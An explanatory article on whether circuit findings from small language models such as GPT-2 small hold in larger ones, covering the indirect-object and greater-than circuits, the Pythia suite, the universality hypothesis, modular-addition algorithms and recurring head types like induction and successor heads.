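# Do circuit findings from small language models hold in larger ones?

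## Circuits in small language models

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use the network's weights and internal values to work out how it computes those probabilities. Many of the field's most detailed results come from small models, especially GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers have traced how GPT-2 small completes certain kinds of sentence to individual components. They call the components that perform one task, together with the connections between them, a circuit. Commercial models are orders of magnitude larger, and it is far from obvious that they contain the circuits found in GPT-2 small in any form.

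### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small, like nearly all language models since, is a transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector at every token position, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a late layer can read what a much earlier layer wrote to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

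Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head distributes its attention over the current token and earlier ones, reads from the residual stream where it attends, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of which token to copy from is separable from the choice of what to copy, so researchers can study each on its own. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. The MLP is a block of neurons that transforms the vector at a single position without reading from other positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Researchers refer to a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head number 6 in layer 9.

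Heads and MLPs are parts of the model, whereas a feature is a direction in the model's internal values that represents some property of the text, such as its being in French. Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It attributes such cases to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. Researchers try to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal values as a sum of a few active features from a very large set. They hope that each feature then has one meaning.

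### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A corrupted version of the prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of IOI in GPT-2 small, lists three reasons the task is convenient: the answer is a single token, success is easy to score, and researchers can vary the names, places and sentence templates in a controlled way.

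Researchers usually score the task by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. In an invented example, the model gives "Mary" a logit of 16.0 and "John" 12.5 on the first prompt. The logit difference is 3.5, and because the ratio of two probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, "Mary" is about 33 times as probable as "John". On the corrupted version of the prompt, the two logits are swapped, so Mary minus John is −3.5. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a name comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the measure for this reason, and adds that plain probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

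The simplest experiment on a component is ablation, which removes the component's contribution to test what the model can no longer do without it. Setting the output to zero is crude, because later parts of the model may depend on its average value. A less disruptive version replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. For IOI, these prompts can have the same grammar but three different names ("When Alice and Tom went to the store, Carol gave a drink to"), so that the average preserves the information that a name belongs in that position but not which name occurred twice.

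Activation patching uses the twin prompts instead. The experimenter runs the model on both, then runs it again on one of them while replacing a single component's output with its value from the other run. In the invented example, replacing one head's output in the normal run with its corrupted value might lower the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.4. The head then accounts for 2.1 of the 7 points between the two runs, or 30%. Putting the head's normal value into the corrupted run might raise the difference only from −3.5 to −2.8, a recovery of 10%. The two results can differ because, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), corrupting a part of a normal run tests whether the part was necessary, while restoring a part of a corrupted run tests whether it was sufficient. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing. *Towards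 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and of corruption could also lead to different conclusions about which components are important.

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the component, so a head that acts on the output directly looks the same as one that acts through another head. Path patching separates the two cases. The experimenter overwrites the head's output but holds the other heads at their values from the original run, so the change can reach the logits only by the direct route. The experimenter can also choose a different destination, such as the input of a particular later head, and so trace the computation backwards from the answer one step at a time.

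Researchers usually test a candidate circuit by measuring its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they ablate or corrupt everything outside the circuit. If the whole model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit alone reaches 3.0, its faithfulness is 3.0 divided by 3.5, or 86%.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used these methods to analyze how GPT-2 small performs IOI. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The researchers attributed most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven types. Together, these heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

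| Type of head | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | word after the first "John" | first "John" | records which word came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals a repeat and where it was |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | word after the first "John" | same signal by another route |
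| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last word | second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last word | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last word | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last word | varies | takes over if name movers fail |

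The computation starts at the second "John", where the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one. Induction heads reach the same result in two steps. In general, an induction head completes a repeated pattern. If the text contained A followed by B and A now appears again, the head attends to B and raises its score. It can find B because a previous-token head has already recorded at B's position that A came before it. In the IOI circuit, the induction heads, like the duplicate-token heads, pass later heads the information that "John" is a repeat and where the earlier "John" stood, rather than predicting B.

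The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where the model has to produce its answer. Wang and colleagues separated two signals in these heads' output, the identity of the repeated name and its position in the sentence. They patched in outputs from prompts in which one or both signals were wrong, and found that position had the larger effect. The logit difference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the identity signal, where each signal counts as 1 if correct and −1 if inverted. With both inverted, the model favoured the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one.

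In the final step, name mover heads attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to. The S-inhibition heads reduce their attention to "John", so the name movers mostly attend to "Mary", with an average attention of 0.59. To check that the copying is general, Wang and colleagues computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

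Two of the seven types were unexpected. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its score, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The researchers found the backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this. Backup heads make it harder to compare circuits between models, since a head can look unimportant in an ablation merely because another head compensates for its loss.

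The circuit's faithfulness was 87%. Wang and colleagues also tested whether it was complete, meaning that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model always does the same damage. The damage matched for randomly chosen sets of heads and for whole types of head. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Ablating any one of them usually did little harm, but ablating all except the first made the model prefer the wrong name.

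In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the account further in GPT-2 small, using prompts that repeat both names ("Mary was happy. John gave a drink to"). A procedure that discards repeated names should fail on these prompts. The full model's logit difference fell from 3.484 to 2.118, but the isolated circuit's was 2.722, a faithfulness of 1.285. They traced the excess to the test itself. Ablating everything outside the circuit had left the duplicate-token heads with access only to the second "John", so the circuit could suppress only that name. A new circuit search on the altered prompts recovered all of the original heads, with some additional connections, so the circuit's components generalized better than the three-step description of what they do.

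### The greater-than circuit

A year later Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, described a circuit in the same model that relies on MLPs for its essential step. Their prompts read "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", so any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. They scored the model by the total probability of the valid years minus that of the invalid ones, which came to 81.7% on average. The corrupted version of each prompt replaces the start year with one ending in 01, so a component run on it has no information about which years the original prompt rules out.

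Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 use it. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the years above the start year, and MLP 11 does the same for roughly the first fifty of them. MLP 8 contributes mainly through its effect on the other three. No single neuron makes the comparison, but when Hanna and colleagues add up the effects of the ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons, the sum gives a rough version of it. With the rest of the model running on corrupted prompts, the circuit kept a score of 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original performance. When only the circuit was corrupted, the score fell to −36.6%.

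Hanna and colleagues then tried other prompts. The circuit recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences about when something started and 88.9% on price ranges. On a bare list of rising years, it recovered only 67.8% until they added one more MLP and two more heads. GPT-2 small also uses the circuit where it should not. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", it uses the same circuit and predicts years after 1732. The circuit therefore computes something narrower than the greater-than relation, and a claim that a larger model "has the greater-than circuit" would need to specify whether the larger model should make the same mistakes.

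### Why small models, and the Pythia suite

The most obvious reason to work on GPT-2 small is that it requires less computation. Path patching requires separate runs of the model for each component under test, and larger models have more components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, while a model of 12 billion parameters with 36 layers of 40 heads has 1,440, and about a hundred times as many pairs of heads that might interact. Each run of the larger model also takes far more computation. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used a faster approximation whose number of runs does not depend on model size, but still left models of 6.9 and 12 billion parameters out of their circuit search because they lacked the computing power. Another reason is that these experiments need the model's weights, and GPT-2's are public. Researchers also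 hoped to learn something general from simple cases. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs, looking for patterns that they could later apply to larger models.

Studying small models limits researchers to tasks simple enough for those models to perform. It is also hard to isolate the effect of size by comparing GPT-2 small with a larger model, because the two will usually differ in training data and design as well. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built a family of models to remove most of these differences. The models come in eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, then 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. All eight saw the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens. The team released 154 snapshots of each model from the course of its training, and also trained a second set of eight on a version of the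 text with near-duplicates removed.

The Pythia models share the same training data, but they vary in more than one dimension of size. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of 8 attention heads, for a total of 128, which is fewer than the 144 in the 160-million-parameter model. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models have 384 heads each but differ in the width of the residual stream. Pythia-160M also differs from GPT-2 small, although both have 12 layers of 12 heads. It encodes word order differently, and its attention heads and MLP run in parallel within each layer, whereas in GPT-2 the MLP runs after the heads and can use their output.

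### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

A common way to compare two circuits is the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components they share divided by the number of different components in the two together. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared components to 1 for identical circuits. Wang and colleagues list 26 heads for IOI, and the greater-than circuit has seven. The two circuits share heads 5.5 and 6.9, so together they contain 31 different heads, and their overlap in heads is 2/31, or about 0.06.

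The overlap needs careful interpretation when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 26 heads lies inside one of 52, the overlap is only 0.5. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes that a label refers to the same component in both circuits. This is true for two tasks in one model and for two snapshots from one training run. It is not true for two separately trained models, because training starts from random values and nothing ties a head's number to its job. Sharing a number does not make head 5.5 in Pythia-160M the counterpart of head 5.5 in GPT-2 small. Researchers therefore have to decide which components correspond before they can compute an overlap between such models.

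### The universality hypothesis

Olah and colleagues raised the general question in *Zoom In*, a paper on image models published two years before the IOI circuit. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that features connect to form circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The third claim is the universality hypothesis. Their circuits were finer-grained than those in GPT-2 small because they used features as nodes, whereas Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads.

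Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture in several image networks with different designs, including AlexNet, InceptionV1 and VGG19. Earlier work had found neurons in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues did not consider this enough, because different features, such as fur and dogs' bodies, tend to appear in the same pictures. They wrote that a proper demonstration would characterise several features, show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

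Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, and an entry established in one network would apply to the rest. If universality is mostly false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this to anatomy in a world where every species had an unrelated body plan, so that there would be little reason to study any animals except humans and a few domestic ones. They also allowed for cases in between, where some lessons carry over from one model to the next and researchers have to learn the others from scratch.

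## What it means for two models to share a mechanism

Because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, "the same circuit" in two separately trained models cannot mean the same head numbers. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what researchers could mean by calling two circuits the same. In an accompanying essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, a model with six layers of four heads, and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If the researcher retrained the model from different random starting values, there would be basically no reason to expect those two heads to do the same job. The layer number is more informative because layers run in a fixed order.

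### Seven senses of "the same"

Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since no two brains are alike. They match cells between animals by gene expression, anatomical connections, firing patterns and other properties. Trott proposes five axes for making such matches in language models: functional, developmental, positional, relational and configurational. Two models can also be "the same" in two other senses, by behaving alike whatever their parts do or by following the same algorithm with different parts.

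| What the models share | The claim | Evidence it needs | Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | They give the same answers to the same prompts, mistakes included | Scores on matched prompts, including unusual ones | none |
| Function of a part | Each has a part that does the same job | Ablation or patching of the part in both models | functional |
| Algorithm | They compute the same intermediate quantities in the same order | Interventions on each quantity that shift both models' answers alike | none |
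| Connections | Parts with matching jobs feed one another in the same pattern | Path patching between the parts in both models | relational |
| Depth | Matching parts sit in the same layer, or the same fraction of the way through | Layer numbers of parts already matched by function | positional |
| Timing | Matching parts appear after the same amount of training text | Snapshots from the training of both models | developmental |
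| Geometry | The internal values or weights form the same shape | Comparison of the shapes, ignoring rotation | configurational |

In the case of the indirect-object circuit, one of these claims can be true when another is false. A larger model could complete the sentences as reliably as GPT-2 small without containing any name mover heads. If it did contain them, it might still find the repeated name in a different way. Researchers could test whether the algorithm is the same by inverting the position and identity signals in the larger model, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2 small, and checking whether its answers shift in the same proportions. Even within GPT-2 small, comparing the parts can lead to a different conclusion from comparing the algorithm, as happened when Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the prompt.

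A claim that two models have a mechanism at the same depth must also specify whether depth means absolute or relative position. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10 of 12. In a 36-layer model, layers 9 and 10 are only about a quarter of the way through, and the same relative position is around layers 27 to 30. Comparing when a mechanism forms during training requires snapshots from training, which most developers don't release.

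Trott thinks two circuits must match in function to count as doing the same thing, and that this is probably the only axis on which they must match. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, but researchers can check it only after finding a functional match, because they have to know which heads correspond before comparing their layers or when they appeared. The configurational axis has the least evidence behind it, and Trott calls the expectation of some order there an intuition.

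To show that two models share an algorithm, researchers normally have to work out the algorithm each one uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a method for estimating whether two models have the same mechanistic interpretation without producing an interpretation of either. It demonstrates the method on toy models and pretrained language models.

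### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition is a useful test of these distinctions because the networks trained on it are small enough for researchers to work out most of what happens inside them. Modular addition is ordinary addition that wraps around at a fixed number. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The task has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so two networks that answer all of them correctly behave identically.

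In the networks Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, each number t becomes a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wt) and sin(wt). Here w is 2πk/59, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. A network uses several circles with different frequencies. Zhong and colleagues described two algorithms that both start from these circles.

The first, which earlier work had already found, is the Clock. It adds the angles of the two points. Since cos(wa + wb) equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), the network has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, and attention can do this. The logit of each candidate answer c then follows

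cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle, so the direction of the midpoint indicates the sum. This calculation needs absolute values rather than multiplication, and an MLP produces those easily. The logit of c follows

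|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on the distance between the two inputs and falls to zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre. On a 12-hour face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Using several circles compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles scored 100%.

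The extra factor also gives a way to tell the algorithms apart by their outputs. Zhong and colleagues divided the spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs the same distance apart by its spread among all pairs, and called this ratio distance irrelevance. It is low if distance explains most of the variation, as the Pizza formula implies. They also measured gradient symmetricity, which is how similarly an output responds to small changes in the first and second inputs. Their two main networks differed only in attention, which was learned in one and fixed to be equal across all positions in the other.

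| | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |

Zhong and colleagues then blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions and varied the width of the network from 32 to 512. More learned attention favoured the Clock, but wider networks needed more of it before they switched to that algorithm. Near the switching point, widening a network was enough to change its algorithm, even with the task and the attention setting held constant. A mechanism found in a small model may therefore not carry over to a larger one, though this evidence comes from one-layer networks with an artificial control on their attention.

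Even the circles were less common than the two main examples suggest. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers met the criterion for circular representations, and the shares for transformers with two, three and four layers were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. In some of the other networks, the representations of the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues as part of its support. Zhong and colleagues used a strict criterion, and many of their networks had unusual attention settings, which may partly explain the low shares. Still, a paper that claims networks share a geometry should also report how many networks lack it.

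### Whether the algorithms agree at a coarser level

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had already looked for one algorithm behind a wider family of tasks. They trained networks on finite groups, which are finite sets with a certain kind of rule for combining any two elements. Examples are the numbers modulo 113, combined by addition, and the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one after the other. In their proposed algorithm, the network represents the two inputs as matrices and multiplies them. To score each candidate answer, it multiplies the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. The correct answer has the largest total. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

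They reported this algorithm in both MLPs and transformers, on seven groups with four random seeds each. The details varied much more. A group has several basic sets of matrices, called irreducible representations, and the ones a network learned changed from seed to seed. Across 50 runs on the rearrangements of five objects, networks most often learned two, but some learned more. Transformers consistently learned fewer than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

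Chughtai and colleagues used these results to distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds only that the models share underlying principles, and that each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily. They concluded that the evidence supported the weak form and counted against the strong one. In the table's terms, their networks shared an algorithm but not the features it operates on.

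The Pizza algorithm was a problem even for the weak form, since it is a different way of solving one of the same tasks. The rearrangement tasks raised another problem. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stander and colleagues later found a different kind of circuit in networks trained under identical conditions. This circuit sorts the group's elements into classes called cosets.

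McCracken and colleagues argue that the disagreements disappear under a more abstract description, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet each condition are evenly spaced and form a coset, and only 10 belongs to both cosets. A network could likewise find a sum modulo 91 by combining partial answers. A prime modulus such as 59 does not split in this way, so they propose an approximate version in which each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency. The groups for different frequencies overlap in different places, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

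On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a graph by the same method while storing it in different data structures. McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, including the designs of Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer of every network, nearly every neuron's values fit a simple wave with a single frequency. Across many training settings, replacing the neurons' values with the fitted waves preserved the networks' accuracy.

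A loose enough description would fit any two networks that give the right answers, so it matters whether this one could have been wrong. The theory behind it predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this logarithmic growth in all three designs they measured. One known exception is MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs. They use every available frequency, which would be 29 for addition modulo 59, while other networks use a handful. McCracken and colleagues could not explain why adding depth or a learned representation reduces the number of frequencies.

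In a second reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the Clock and Pizza networks barely differ even in implementation. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and released, grouped the neurons that share a frequency, and examined the shape that each group's joint inputs trace over all pairs of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints would. The neurons of the two designs also had very similar distributions of preferred inputs across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

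In their appendix, however, gradient symmetricity still separates the two designs on average, although individual networks overlap. The statistical distance between the designs is 0.775 on that measure, compared with about 0.03 for the neurons' preferred inputs. Some neurons in the networks with learned attention also carry a component that depends on a + b, the quantity that the Clock computes. The two designs therefore have nearly the same geometry in their first layer, but their outputs respond differently to the two inputs. Whether they share an algorithm depends on which of these measurements defines it, so researchers who choose different measurements can attribute different algorithms to the same trained network.

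### Previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on one of the simplest components in a language model, the attention head that attends to the token immediately before the current one. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. For each size there were nine models trained from different random seeds, making 36 in all. Trott ran them on sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training, and gave each head h a score:

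R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head directs from token i to token j. The score is the average share that goes to the preceding token. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. For example, if a head reading a four-token sentence gives the preceding token 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, it scores 0.8.

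For each model and each point in training, Trott took the highest score of any head. These scores began to rise at around training step 1,000 in models of every size, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve with training step as its only input accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 models (R-squared of 0.95). Individual models' curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

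The position of the heads was less regular. The strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some of the nine 14-million-parameter models and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, scores showed some sign of peaking in the middle layers, and later layers scored lower on average. The results on position also changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself, though the findings on timing stayed the same.

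Model size had a modest but systematic effect on the timing. In larger models the score began its sharp rise earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak. Two models of different sizes also resembled each other more closely when both were large. The higher peaks may partly reflect the number of heads, because Trott took the maximum over 24 heads in the smallest model and 384 in the largest. A bigger pool tends to contain a higher maximum even if the typical head is no different. Very few of the 16 snapshots come from after the first 1,000 steps, so the data show the start of the rise much more precisely than its later course.

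The study's main limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that it measured attention patterns and not causal effects. A head can attend to the previous token at every position and still write nothing that later layers use. The results show that heads with the same attention pattern appear at a similar time in models of up to 410 million parameters. To show that these heads also share a function, researchers would have to ablate them in each model and compare what the models can no longer do.

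## Attention heads that recur in larger models

Trott's search for previous-token heads illustrates the weakest form of transfer that is still useful. Researchers define a type of head by what it does, then look for it in models of other sizes. A positive result doesn't establish how many such heads a model has, where they are, or which other parts use their output. Several types recur in models ranging from tens of millions to more than 10 billion parameters. In most cases, researchers tested for the heads in many models but ablated them in only a few, usually small ones.

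### Induction heads

In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads signal that a name is a repeat, but more generally they predict the next token of a repeated pattern. Suppose each word is one token, a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", and the model has just read "Mrs" again. At each earlier position, a previous-token head has recorded which token came before it. The induction head compares "Mrs" with these records, finds the match at "Dursley", attends there and raises the logit of "Dursley" as the next token.

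The same steps work for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. They need at least two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A initially have no information in common. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the first A to the second A, and the induction head then attends to the position after the first A. Two models can therefore both have induction heads but implement them with different algorithms.

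To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues run a model on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Random tokens form no familiar phrases, so only the repetition makes the second half predictable. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a standard score for the attention part, for N tokens repeated once:

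I(h) = [A(N + 1, 2) + A(N + 2, 3) + … + A(2N − 1, N)] / (N − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, as in Trott's score. With N = 4, the first term of the sum is the attention from position 5, where the first token recurs, to position 2. In each of the eight small open models in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head scores at least 0.869, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

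Olsson and colleagues tested whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. They studied 34 models, including a series of six from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training. A gap of 0.4 means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period at every size, and neither change happened in ordinary one-layer models. When the researchers altered one-layer models so that each head could also match on the preceding token,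 in-context learning appeared in them too.

The causal evidence was strongest in small models without MLPs, where Olsson and colleagues used ablations to attribute almost all of the in-context learning to induction heads. In small models with MLPs, they considered the ablations only suggestive that induction heads were the main cause. They had no ablations for the series that reached 13 billion parameters, and only about 15 snapshots of each of those models. For large models, they relied on the matching timing and the resemblance to small models. They suggested, as an alternative, that larger models have room for other heads that combine information across layers, and that these might form in the same period and account for more of the in-context learning.

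Olsson and colleagues examined a few individual heads in a model with 13 billion parameters. One that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching word when a sentence reappeared in French and German. Another sorted phrases such as "purple lion" into categories, and directed about 65% of its attention to earlier examples from the right category. They suggested that induction heads in large models can match by meaning as well as by exact token. These were selected examples, so they show that such heads exist but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on them.

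*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model's performance also dropped sharply but stayed above chance. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating induction heads easily breaks Llama-3.1-8B.

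Other components besides induction heads also contribute to copying. In *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroing the top induction head in Pythia-70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Models can also copy better with fewer induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate component for copying from the context. These models reproduced random sequences more accurately than standard models, with 4 induction heads compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models.

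### Successor heads

A successor head advances a token to the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". Gould, Ong and colleagues (*Successor Heads*, 2023) identify these heads from a model's weights, without running the model on any sentences. They take a token's initial vector, pass it through the first MLP, and calculate which logits the head would raise if it attended only to that token. For "Monday", the head succeeds if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. They repeat this for eight kinds of sequence, including numbers up to 200, months and letters. They count a head as a successor head if it succeeds on more than half of the tokens across all eight.

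Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Their test shows only what a head would write if it attended to the right token. To study a head in use, they took the highest-scoring one in Pythia-1.4B and ran the model on 128 random passages from its training data. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average and recorded which predictions got worse. Predictions of a successor accounted for 38.2% of the head's reduction in loss. The head also helped to complete acronyms, so "successor head" describes only part of what it does. They also report an experiment in which successor heads were necessary for continuing numbered lists.

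The heads also seem to use similar inputs in different models. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Pythia-1.4B that represent a token's position in its sequence modulo 10. One feature, for example, is active for "2", "32", "February" and "twelve". A linear classifier trained only on numerals gave the right position modulo 10 for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. Replacing the feature for 5 with the one for 7 in the vector for "fifth" made the head favour "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They did not work for days or letters. Gould and colleagues report similar features in other models and say their results support the weak form of universality that Chughtai and colleagues proposed.

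### Copy-suppression heads

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the score of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains this as one case of something the head does on all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely.

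McDougall and colleagues checked both halves of this description against the weights. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall the most. For 95.72%, when the model predicts a token, the head attends to it more than to any other. They then removed everything the head does except lowering the logits of tokens the model is already predicting. This reduced version kept 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over a large sample of web text.

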